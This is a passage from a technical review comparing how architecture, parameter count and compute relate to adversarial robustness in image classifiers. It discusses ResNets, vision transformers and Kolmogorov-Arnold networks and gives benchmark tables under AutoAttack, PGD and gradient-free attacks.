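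Tests with AutoAttack confirmed the benefit of a narrow last stage. With nearly equal parameter counts of 68 and 66 million, the redesigned network led the standard one by 0.85 points after standard adversarial training, compared with 2.26 points under PGD. With TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, it led by 1.63 points under AutoAttack.

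The same tests show a larger difference between architecture families. After standard adversarial training, VGG-11, a plain convolutional network with 9.2 million parameters, had 39.84% accuracy under AutoAttack. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, had 50.34% with 7.0 million, and the wide residual network had 49.18% with 66 million. The smallest of the three networks had the highest accuracy, so parameter count did not determine the ranking.

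### The 2018 survey and later comparisons between families

The idea that architecture matters more than size predates these experiments. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, all with ordinary training. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed its classification of an image from the correct class to a chosen wrong one. AlexNet, a 2012 network with eight layers and about 60 million parameters, required the largest perturbations. Networks of the same family had similar robustness despite differing in size. Among ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks, the deeper ones were slightly more robust to perturbations measured in the maximum norm.

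Su and colleagues support their conclusion by contrasting AlexNet with a MobileNet that has about 1.4 million parameters and is much easier to attack. This pair is poor evidence against an effect of size, because AlexNet is also about forty times larger. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 are a better match, at 60 and 60.6 million parameters. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the networks with the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On that line, the smallest successful perturbation is about 0.038 of the colour range at AlexNet's accuracy and 0.018 at ResNet-v2-152's.

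AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 differ in both layout and accuracy. AlexNet classifies 56.9% of ImageNet images correctly and ResNet-v2-152 classifies 77.8%, and the survey found that more accurate networks were generally easier to attack. The 18 networks also took images of different sizes, which affects vulnerability when the attack's change to each pixel is limited. Members of a family often share training choices as well as a layout, so the similarity within families could come from either.

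Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar pattern in newer networks. They divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so that less accurate networks did not automatically score lower. Larger networks within a family tended to be more robust, but the difference was sometimes marginal and did not appear in every family. There was little correlation between size and robustness across families.

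They propose replacing parameter count with effective dimensionality, which roughly measures how many directions in weight space the data determine. It is the sum of λ/(λ + z) over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, where z is a positive constant. A direction in which the loss is steeply curved adds almost one to the sum, and a flat direction adds almost zero. With z = 1, a network with three parameters and eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5.

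Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust, and in most families the larger networks had lower values. The exceptions were the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR. Khachaturov and Mullins also found that adversarial training lowers effective dimensionality, but do not claim that the relationship is causal. Like gradient norm, effective dimensionality is a result of training, so the same objection to matching applies.

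### The NAS-Bench-201 networks

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) avoids one of the main weaknesses of surveys by comparing networks trained with the same recipe. It tests every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a collection built for research on automatic architecture search. Each network repeats a small cell in which six connections link four points. Each connection performs one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, copying its input, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct networks.

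The creators of NAS-Bench-201 had trained each network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with only random flips and crops as augmentation. There was no adversarial training. Jung and colleagues ran four attacks on the resulting 19,398 networks at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255:

- the one-step fast gradient sign method;
- PGD with 40 steps, aimed at the class that the network considered least likely;
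- Auto-PGD with 100 steps and the cross-entropy loss;
- Square Attack with 5,000 random-search steps.

Parameter count here means the number of weights in a cell's filters, with 9 for each 3×3 convolution and 1 for each 1×1 convolution. Networks with higher counts were generally more robust. But 408 of the networks had the same count of 18, from two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Their mean robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and budgets, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Parameter count explains none of this difference, because it is the same for all of them.

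Of the 20 most robust of these networks, most had one convolution feeding into the other, and none had a convolution running directly from the cell's input to its output. Replacing one 3×3 convolution with average pooling in the most accurate network in the whole collection also made that network smaller and more robust. This agrees with the average-pooling experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

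The range from 0.21 to 0.40 probably overstates the effect of layout. Its ends are the worst and best of 408 trained networks, so chance differences between training runs widen it, and those networks were not matched on clean accuracy. The average also combines strong and weak attacks. When Liang and Huang tested ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at 4/255, the networks had essentially no robust accuracy, so much of the variation presumably comes from smaller perturbation budgets or weaker attacks.

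Architecture rankings depend heavily on the choice of attack. Networks found by searching for the highest accuracy under the one-step attack at 1/255 averaged 69.10% under that attack but only 23.18% under Auto-PGD. The best network in the collection reached 54.02% under Auto-PGD. Networks that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others under the one-step attack, but under the other attacks the correlation between datasets was close to zero or negative. An architecture's advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on other images.

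Jung and colleagues also tested gradient size as a predictor on the same networks. They averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over 2,560 images, ranked the networks by this average, and compared that ranking with the one by robust accuracy. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The Jacobian norm correlated well with robustness to the one-step attack, and to the other attacks at small budgets. At larger budgets the correlation was poor, especially for Auto-PGD. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, gave similar results.

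The straight-line approximation predicts this result, but the result does not show whether gradient size or parameter count is the better predictor overall. The researchers presented the effect of parameter count as scatter plots and did not report how well the Jacobian norm ranked the 408 networks of equal size. A mediating role for gradients would be easiest to see among those networks.

### Fixed parameter budgets on ImageNet

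The NAS-Bench-201 networks are small and were not adversarially trained. Peng, Xu and colleagues (*RobArch*, 2023) compared adversarially trained ImageNet networks of roughly the same size. They started from ResNet-50 and changed one part of its design at a time, usually adjusting widths to stay near 26 million parameters. They trained more than 150 networks. For speed, they used 15 epochs of adversarial training with a one-step attack, then tested the networks with ten-step PGD at 4/255.

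Their experiments with filter size show how parameter count can confound a comparison. Enlarging ResNet-50's 3×3 filters to 7×7 raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 34.67%, but also raised the parameter count from 26 to 76 million. When they later compared ways to enlarge an improved design to about 46 million parameters, robust accuracy was 41.00% with larger filters, 41.43% with extra width and 42.06% with extra depth. Much of the apparent benefit of larger filters may therefore have come from the added parameters.

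Other changes helped without adding parameters. Redistributing ResNet-50's blocks to put more in the first three stages and only one in the last raised robust accuracy to 33.33%. Reducing the last stage is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results of Huang, Wang and colleagues. In an already improved network, replacing ReLU with SiLU added 2.9 points.

Peng and colleagues combined the successful changes into a design called RobArch. They trained it with full adversarial training, using the configuration earlier researchers had used for ResNet-50 and its wider version, WideResNet50-2. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

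| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.87 | 34.96 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 69 | 68.41 | 38.14 |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 70.17 | 44.14 |
| RobArch-M | 46 | 71.88 | 46.26 |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 73.44 | 48.94 |

Making ResNet-50 about 2.6 times larger added 3.2 points, while redesigning it at the same size added 9.2. Within the RobArch family, a fourfold increase in size added 4.8 points. So size and layout both matter, but layout matters more in this comparison. Clean and robust accuracy rise together in the table, unlike in the survey of ordinarily trained networks.

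Two features of the study favour RobArch. The researchers chose its parts using the same ImageNet validation images they used to report its accuracy, so some of its lead may be due to selection. The fast training method was also unstable. When they shrank the filters in the first layer, for example, the network learned to resist only the one-step attack and had no robustness to PGD. Some design rules may therefore reflect which networks train stably with that method.

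### Equal parameters or equal compute?

Peng and colleagues fixed the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. Layers with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, because a convolution reuses its weights at every position in the image. In WRN-34-10, a typical layer in the first stage connects 160 channels to 160 channels with 3×3 filters, so it has 9 × 160 × 160 = 230,400 weights. It applies them at 32 × 32 positions, for about 236 million multiplications. A typical layer in the last stage has 640 channels and 3.7 million weights, sixteen times as many, but it needs the same number of multiplications because it applies them at only 8 × 8 positions.

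The best network in the 125-network experiment had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. A network with 1, 1 and 3 blocks had almost exactly the same number of parameters, 22.2 million, but scored below 50%. The first network does about four times as much computation, based on a count of the layers in each: about 7.6 billion multiplications per image, compared with 1.9 billion for the second.

The network with a narrow last stage (width factor 4) was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, even though it has fewer parameters and uses less computation. It requires about 4.8 billion multiplications, compared with 6.7 billion for the WRN-34-10. Neither parameter count nor computation can therefore explain its advantage.

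Mixture-of-experts networks separate parameter count from computation even further. Some of their layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each input to only one or a few of them. Suppose a network has eight experts with 10 million parameters each and uses one per input. Ignoring the router and shared layers, it has 80 million parameters but needs only as much computation as a conventional network with 10 million.

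Suppose conventional networks with 10 and 80 million parameters have robust accuracies of 50% and 54%, and the mixture-of-experts network has 52%. That is two points above the smaller network, which uses the same compute, and two points below the larger one, which has the same number of parameters. Both results are correct, but comparing at equal compute is more useful to someone with limited processing power, and comparing at equal parameters is more useful to someone with limited memory. Parameter count also overstates how much of the mixture-of-experts network handles any one image, which makes it a particularly poor proxy for capacity here.

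Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed compute instead, measured in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations per input). They adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, including 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths on CIFAR-10. Robustness varied considerably among networks with the same compute budget, but it had no substantial correlation with total depth or total width.

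At a fixed budget, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Robustness was highest when the number of blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors, and it fell quickly beyond that point. The RobustResNet family combines this rule with a redesigned block. The table compares it with standard wide residual networks (WRN), WRN-34-R (the enlarged narrow-last-stage design), and three designs from automatic architecture search (RobNet, RACL and AdvRush). All the networks received the same TRADES training, and the accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 are averages of three runs.

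| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet | 33.3 | 5.10 | 47.48 | 23.69 |
| RACL | 32.5 | 4.93 | 51.37 | 25.65 |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 4.97 | 52.90 | 25.27 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 51.66 | 25.26 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 54.42 | 26.75 |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 51.97 | 25.47 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23 | 26.31 |
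| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63 | 26.28 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80 | 26.12 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 56.29 | 29.00 |

In this table, the choice among three layouts matters much more than a sevenfold difference in parameter count. RobNet, RACL and AdvRush are closely matched in parameters, compute and training, yet their CIFAR-10 results span 5.4 points. Increasing the standard design from 36.5 to 267 million parameters added only 1.1 points. The ranking of the layouts varies by dataset, since AdvRush beats RACL on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on CIFAR-100.

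The size of WRN-34-R's advantage depends on whether it is compared with a model of similar parameter count or similar compute. On CIFAR-10, it leads WRN-34-12, which has about as many parameters but uses half the compute, by 1.26 points. It leads WRN-46-14, which uses similar compute but has almost twice as many parameters, by 0.60 points. On CIFAR-100, its lead is 0.84 points over WRN-34-12 and 0.03 over WRN-46-14.

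RobustResNet-A1 beats WRN-28-10 by 2.8 points with about half the parameters and slightly less compute. Huang, Lu and colleagues developed the design through many experiments on the same datasets, so its lead may partly reflect selection. A more direct test isolated the design's new block in networks with about 270 million parameters and 39 billion FLOPs. Replacing the standard block with the new one raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%, while parameters and compute each differed by about 1%.

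Even when networks are matched in size, a component's effect on robustness can depend on the experiment. Squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that rescales each channel according to the whole image, reduced robustness in the residual networks of Huang, Lu and colleagues until they added an extra connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that the module improved robustness on ImageNet, even after they narrowed the network to offset the module's added parameters. The two groups used different images, networks and training methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

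## Do claims that an architecture is more robust survive a matched comparison?

In March 2021, two papers reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but they tested different kinds of robustness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested the networks against adversarial attacks. In its revised version, a transformer reached 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with small perturbations, while no convolutional network exceeded 16.7%. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) used out-of-distribution images, such as blurred photographs, which differ from the training data but were not designed by an attacker. According to Bai and colleagues, transformers did considerably better on such images after pre-training on enough data.

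### Public checkpoints of unequal size

Shao and colleagues attacked published networks that other people had trained. ViT-B/16 has 87 million weights and was pretrained on 14 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. ResNet-18 has 12 million weights and was trained only on ImageNet. Size can't explain the whole gap in robustness, though, because VGG16, a convolutional network, has 138 million weights, and a transformer with 49 million resisted attack better than ViT-B/16. Two of the convolutional networks had also been trained on far more images than the transformers.

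One finding by Shao and colleagues confounds architecture with size. T2T-ViT-14 and T2T-ViT-24, which both place transformer blocks after a module that merges neighbouring patches, had robust accuracies of 12.9% and 20.8%. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to ten extra transformer blocks, but the second network's layers are also a third wider, and it has 64 million weights instead of 22 million.

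A better-matched pair is ViT-B/16 and a hybrid that takes ResNet-50 features instead of raw patches. Shao and colleagues list both at 87 million weights, with the same pre-training, and found the hybrid less robust. They suggest that convolutions pick up more of an image's fine, high-frequency detail, and that attackers exploit it.

They also compared the families by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the result. Transformers had significantly better guarantees. Gradient masking cannot produce this advantage, because the method does not use gradients. However, the guarantee covers the network together with the noise and a denoising step, and the families still differ in size and training.

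Bai and colleagues objected that both papers compared networks of unequal size, and that Shao and colleagues also compared networks trained in different ways. In their revision, Shao and colleagues defended their use of public checkpoints, arguing that each network's designers had tuned it well and that a single training recipe could favour some networks over others. The concern about a single recipe is reasonable, and Bai and colleagues' own experiments support it. But designers usually tune for accuracy on clean images, so a published network may be close to its best accuracy and still far from the best robustness its architecture allows.

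### DeiT-S against ResNet-50

The matched pair was DeiT-S (22 million weights) and ResNet-50 (25 million). After ordinary training, both had zero accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255. Bai and colleagues therefore trained both adversarially at that budget, using a one-step attack to save time.

DeiT-S at first failed to learn, reaching only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD, because its usual augmentations combined with the attack made the training images too hard. When Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentations gradually over the first ten epochs, accuracy rose to about 44%. The table shows the final results in per cent, with all attacks at 4/255.

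| Network | Activation function | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The transformer was nine percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack when both used their usual activation functions. The two networks were almost the same size, so unequal size cannot explain the gap. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLUs with GELUs eliminated the gap without adding any weights.

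The training recipe matters just as much. Bai and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with the usual ResNet recipe of momentum SGD and no strong augmentation. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%, slightly below that of the ReLU ResNet-50. The transformer led by eight points when each network had a recipe that suited it, but that lead disappeared when both used the ResNet recipe. The two could not be compared on the transformer's recipe, because strong augmentation and AdamW both disrupted ResNet-50's adversarial training.

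The nine-point effect of GELU may depend on the training method. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gained only about one point from the same replacement in ResNet-50. Their baseline, which Peng and colleagues also used, was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ReLUs. It reached 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255, close to DeiT-S's 35.50%. The researchers did not all use the same test images, so small differences mean little, but 34.96% is far above the 26.41% in the table. Bai and colleagues' one-step training may have worked unusually badly for the ReLU network. If so, better training would have closed most of the gap with DeiT-S without GELU.

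### Does an activation function belong to the architecture?

Bai and colleagues count GELU as part of the transformer's "training recipe", which lets them conclude that convolutional networks are equally robust once they adopt the recipe. If architecture is defined as a network's layers and operations, GELU is part of the architecture. The trained network still uses GELU to compute every prediction, whereas an optimiser or an augmentation affects predictions only through the weights.

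On this definition, the standard ResNet-50 and DeiT-S did differ in robustness because of their architectures, at least under Bai and colleagues' training, but the component responsible is not specific to transformers. One could reasonably choose DeiT-S over the standard ResNet-50 on this evidence. The evidence does not show that attention makes a network robust, because a convolutional network reached the same accuracy without it.

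The experiment is also incomplete because the results don't include a DeiT-S with ReLU. If that network also scored about 26%, the activation function would matter equally in both architectures. If it still scored 35%, attention might protect a network from the harm ReLU does, and the transformer would have an advantage that doesn't appear when both networks use GELU.

### Patch attacks and unfamiliar photographs

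In a patch attack, the attacker pastes small patches onto an image and can change the covered pixels by any amount. Bai and colleagues used a patch attack that chooses textures from a dictionary, with four patches covering at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, although the two were equally accurate on clean images.

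The transformer's 28-point lead came from augmentation. DeiT-S was trained with three strong augmentations and ResNet-50 with none. One of the three, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, which resembles the attack. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 49.1%. All three together raised it to 48.6%, which is the fairest figure to compare with DeiT-S because the augmentations match. The best of eight combinations raised ResNet-50 to 52.4%, but Bai and colleagues tried no alternative combinations on DeiT-S.

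Out-of-distribution images gave the opposite result. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, DeiT-S classified 12.2% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 3.2%. Better augmentation raised ResNet-50 only to 6.3%. Bai and colleagues then trained each network to imitate the other's outputs, and the DeiT-S architecture kept its advantage whichever network was the teacher. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S reached 5.2%, while a DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 that scored 4.5% reached 10.9%.

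Longer training and a larger convolutional network narrowed the gap between transformers and convolutional networks on ImageNet-A. After 300 epochs, the transformer DeiT-S reached 19.2%, compared with 17.6% for ResNet-101, which has twice as many weights and about the same clean accuracy. The claim that transformers handle unfamiliar images better therefore held in a weaker form in the matched comparison, but the claim that they resist attack better did not hold.

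### Attention and convolution in the same layout

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in much more than attention. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, came closer to isolating it, by comparing three networks of similar size and compute:

- ConvNeXt-T, a modernised ResNet that shrinks the image grid in stages;
- ViT-S, a transformer that cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid throughout;
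- isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which also keeps one grid of 16×16-pixel patches but uses convolutions where ViT-S uses attention.

They trained each network with two kinds of stem, the part that first processes the image. The ordinary patch stem cuts the image into separate patches, while the convolutional stem shrinks it through a few small overlapping filters and adds very few weights. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Each row after the first adds one change to the training in the row above.

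| Adversarial training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | Isotropic, new stem | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 37.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| From a trained ordinary network | 41.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| With heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| For 300 epochs | 48.6 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 49.5 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

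With patch stems, replacing attention with convolution made practically no difference, as ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt never differ by more than 0.7 points. The two convolutional networks differ by 2.7 to 8.0 points, so the staged layout, or the smaller patches that come with it, mattered more than the choice between attention and convolution. With the new stem, however, attention has an advantage of 0.9 to 2.5 points over convolution in the same layout.

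The ranking of ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S depends on the recipe. With the new stem, ConvNeXt-T leads by 3.2 points in the first row, trails by 2.1 in the second, and leads by 1.4 in the last. The second row alone would suggest that the transformer is more robust. The recipe also changes each network's robustness by much more than the gap between them. ViT-S with the new stem gains 13.7 points from the first row to the last, with no change in size or layout.

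A convolutional stem improved robustness in every row, whereas Shao and colleagues found that adding convolutional features to a transformer reduced it. Shao and colleagues used a different stem, most of a ResNet-50, and only Singh and colleagues used adversarial training. Part of the improvement below the first row may also come from extra training. No trained networks with the new stem existed, so Singh and colleagues gave these versions another 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training. This does not affect the first row, where the stem added between 0.5 and 2.6 points.

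The stem had a larger effect on accuracy against attacks not used in training. Under the simplest training recipe with patch stems, ViT-S kept 35.5% accuracy against Euclidean perturbations and ConvNeXt-T kept 28.9%. With convolutional stems, ViT-S kept 39.2% and ConvNeXt-T kept 40.2%, so the transformer's apparent advantage in generalising to another kind of attack disappeared.

### Twenty architectures on small images

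Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. They did not match sizes, which range from 0.68 to 55.85 million weights, because "simply aligning model sizes would cause training collapse". This limits matched comparisons in practice, since an architecture may train well only within a certain range of widths and depths. Comparing it at another size can test how well it trains more than how robust it is.

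Instead of matching the networks fully, they picked three pairs of roughly equal size. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in the maximum norm, the attack limit that all the networks were trained against. It also gives worst-case accuracy, the share of images that a network classified correctly under every attack. The other attacks limited either the Euclidean length of the change or the sum of the changes to all colour values.

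| Network | Weights (millions) | AutoAttack, maximum norm (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt (convolutional) | 9.12 | 42.66 | 12.18 |
| ViT (transformer) | 9.78 | 38.00 | 29.24 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 23.52 | 45.40 | 14.32 |
| ViTAE (transformer with convolutions) | 23.18 | 33.22 | 28.13 |
| DenseNet (convolutional) | 1.12 | 44.02 | 19.48 |
| MLP-Mixer (neither) | 0.68 | 31.81 | 27.42 |

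In every pair, the convolutional network is more robust than the transformer to the attack it was trained on but less robust in the worst case. Either architecture can therefore be called more robust, depending on how the same trained networks are evaluated. Parameter count explains little of either result. WideResNet has fifty times as many weights as DenseNet but is only 0.11 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

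The worst-case ranking depends on the size of the Euclidean and sum-of-changes budgets. Liu and colleagues allowed a Euclidean change of 1.5, while a change of 8/255 to every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An attacker with a Euclidean budget can concentrate almost all of the change in a few pixels. ResNet's accuracy was 17.52% under the Euclidean attack and 15.90% under the attack that limits the sum of changes, so these two attacks determined most of its worst-case figure. If their budgets were smaller, the maximum-norm attack would determine the result for more images, and the convolutional networks might rank higher.

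Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' better worst-case accuracy to attention, arguing that attention layers learn sparse weights, most of them close to zero, and that sparse weights generalise better to new attacks. Their experiments support only a modest effect. CoAtNet, a hybrid network whose stages can use either attention or convolution, reached 30.30% worst-case accuracy with attention in three of its four stages (17.4 million weights) and 27.64% with convolution throughout (16.0 million). With attention in just one stage, it scored 26.69%, lower than with none. Pushing a ResNet's weights towards zero during training improved its result by only about two points.

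Patch size had a much larger effect. PVTv2, the transformer with the best worst-case accuracy, normally uses 4×4-pixel patches on CIFAR-10. When Liu and colleagues reduced them to single pixels, its accuracy under maximum-norm AutoAttack rose from 38.18% to 46.58%, but its worst-case accuracy fell from 33.54% to 21.10%. It then behaved much like the convolutional networks, even though it still had attention layers. The smaller patches also require more computation, since there are sixteen times as many.

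Transformers also vary too widely to have a single level of robustness. Worst-case accuracy among the architectures with attention ranged from 33.54% down to 8.76% for CvT, which combines attention with convolution. VGG, a plain convolutional network, scored 25.32%, slightly more than Swin. ViT's lead over ResNet was smaller on ImageNet, at 24.77% to 20.08%.

### KANs with equal parameter counts

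Researchers also disagree about whether Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection, are more robust. KANs are usually compared with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks with fixed activation functions. Advocates of KANs expect the learned curves to give smoother functions with smaller Lipschitz constants. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) summarises earlier comparisons with conflicting results. For example, Ostanin and colleagues found MLPs more robust on handwritten digits, while Ibrahum and colleagues found that a standard KAN did worse than an MLP on traffic signs but that a KAN version of MLP-Mixer did better than the original.

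Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared fully connected KANs with MLPs, and convolutional KANs with ordinary convolutional networks, at three sizes, with parameter counts matched to within about 10%. They trained both networks in each pair for 20 epochs. The table shows part of their results for networks without adversarial training. Each cell gives the KAN first and the network it was matched with second. Accuracies are in per cent, at a perturbation budget of 32/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

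| Pair | Weights (millions) | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, small | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.09 / 2.38 | 0.00 / 0.30 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, medium | 4.7 / 5.0 | 0.00 / 3.27 | 0.00 / 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, large | 35.7 / 33.7 | 24.20 / 2.38 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, small | 27.1 / 26.3 | 38.39 / 27.38 | 1.13 / 0.02 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, medium | 58.6 / 53.6 | 57.93 / 0.39 | 14.78 / 0.00 |
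| Convolutional, MNIST, large | 120.6 / 110.7 | 56.84 / 5.15 | 18.89 / 0.00 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, small | 34.9 / 34.2 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, medium | 74.3 / 69.4 | 0.39 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, large | 152.0 / 142.2 | 0.19 / 1.48 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Alter and colleagues conclude that large fully connected KANs are much more robust than large MLPs. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the large KAN keeps 24.20% accuracy on MNIST. But AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for every image, so the KAN had no robust accuracy at this budget and Square Attack had missed some of the perturbations. NES, another attack without access to gradients, also reduced the KAN's accuracy to zero and left the MLP with 5.25%. NES estimates a slope by averaging over many random changes, so small irregularities in the learned curves would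 disrupt it less than they disrupt PGD.

The evidence for an advantage is stronger for convolutional KANs. On MNIST, the medium and large KANs kept 14.78% and 18.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary networks of nearly equal total size kept none. The KANs also led under all three attacks that use no gradients. This advantage did not carry over to colour images, where both families kept almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any network was 0.80%, and under Square Attack the large ordinary network kept 34.8% accuracy, compared with 22.2% for the large KAN.

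Matching total weights also leaves a large difference in the layers under comparison. Each connection in the fully connected KANs carries ten weights, so the small KAN has 64 hidden units and the MLP has 640. In the convolutional pairs, most of the weights belong to ordinary fully connected layers at the end, which both networks have. The layouts that Alter and colleagues list for MNIST imply that the convolutional layers hold about 0.83 million weights in the small KAN and 0.09 million in its counterpart, and 17.3 and 7.4 million in the large pair. The totals match to within 10%, but the convolutional layers, the only ones that differ in kind, differ twofold to ninefold in number of weights. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the extra weights caused the KANs' advantage, although that advantage was smallest in the small pair, where the imbalance is greatest.

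### KANs after adversarial training

The comparison is more informative after adversarial training, which keeps accuracy above zero on both kinds of image. Alter and colleagues trained fully connected pairs on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and convolutional pairs on CIFAR-10. SimBA, like Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each cell again lists the KAN's accuracy first, in per cent.

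| Pair | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST, small | 79.2 / 85.6 | 62.1 / 49.1 | 55.8 / 53.0 | 54.2 / 47.4 |
| KMNIST, medium | 89.0 / 95.2 | 72.4 / 66.0 | 71.0 / 70.6 | 69.4 / 63.7 |
| KMNIST, large | 74.9 / 74.1 | 57.8 / 41.9 | 53.2 / 46.4 | 51.9 / 40.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 64.3 / 66.0 | 31.3 / 23.7 | 50.2 / 46.6 | 35.6 / 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 65.8 / 66.3 | 34.6 / 21.5 | 52.3 / 44.2 | 39.6 / 27.2 |
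| CIFAR-10, large | 66.6 / 66.4 | 35.6 / 25.0 | 52.4 / 45.2 | 40.6 / 28.6 |

The KAN leads in every pair and under every attack, but PGD exaggerates the lead on KMNIST. There, both gradient-free attacks did more damage than PGD to the small and large KANs, a sign of partly masked gradients. If each network is judged by the most damaging attack in the table, the small KAN's lead falls from 13.0 points to 6.7 and the large KAN's from 15.9 to 11.0. Alter and colleagues ran the gradient-free attacks on only 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

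On CIFAR-10, PGD was the most damaging of these attacks for both families. Under PGD, the KANs kept between 7.6 and 13.1 points more accuracy than the ordinary networks, with nearly the same clean accuracy. This is the study's best evidence for KANs, though it does not include AutoAttack. The ordinary networks were also weak baselines. The large one, with 142 million weights, kept 25.0% accuracy under PGD. In experiments by Huang, Wang and colleagues, a VGG-11 with 9.2 million weights kept 39.84% under the stronger AutoAttack at the same budget, which is also more than the best KAN kept under PGD. With longer training, the ordinary networks might catch up, or both families might improve and the gap remain.

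### Differences among KANs

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (August 2026) covers three newer KAN designs and measures how much they differ from one another. It includes no MLP or ordinary convolutional network, no gradient-free attack and no parameter counts, so it cannot settle whether KANs have an advantage at equal size. Meymani and Razavi-Far adversarially trained the models, then attacked them using PGD at 8/255 with 100 steps and three restarts. On CIFAR-10, PoolKANNeXt kept 54.59% accuracy, KAN-Mixers 41.37% and KANICE 37.32%. This 17-point range is wider than any lead Alter and colleagues found for KANs on the same dataset.

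On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, KAN-Mixers came first with 68.85% and PoolKANNeXt second with 63.02%. Training length may have affected these rankings, since KANICE trained for 200 epochs, KAN-Mixers for 50 and PoolKANNeXt for 30. Two of the designs also combine KAN components with ordinary convolutions, so their scores don't isolate the effect of learned curves.

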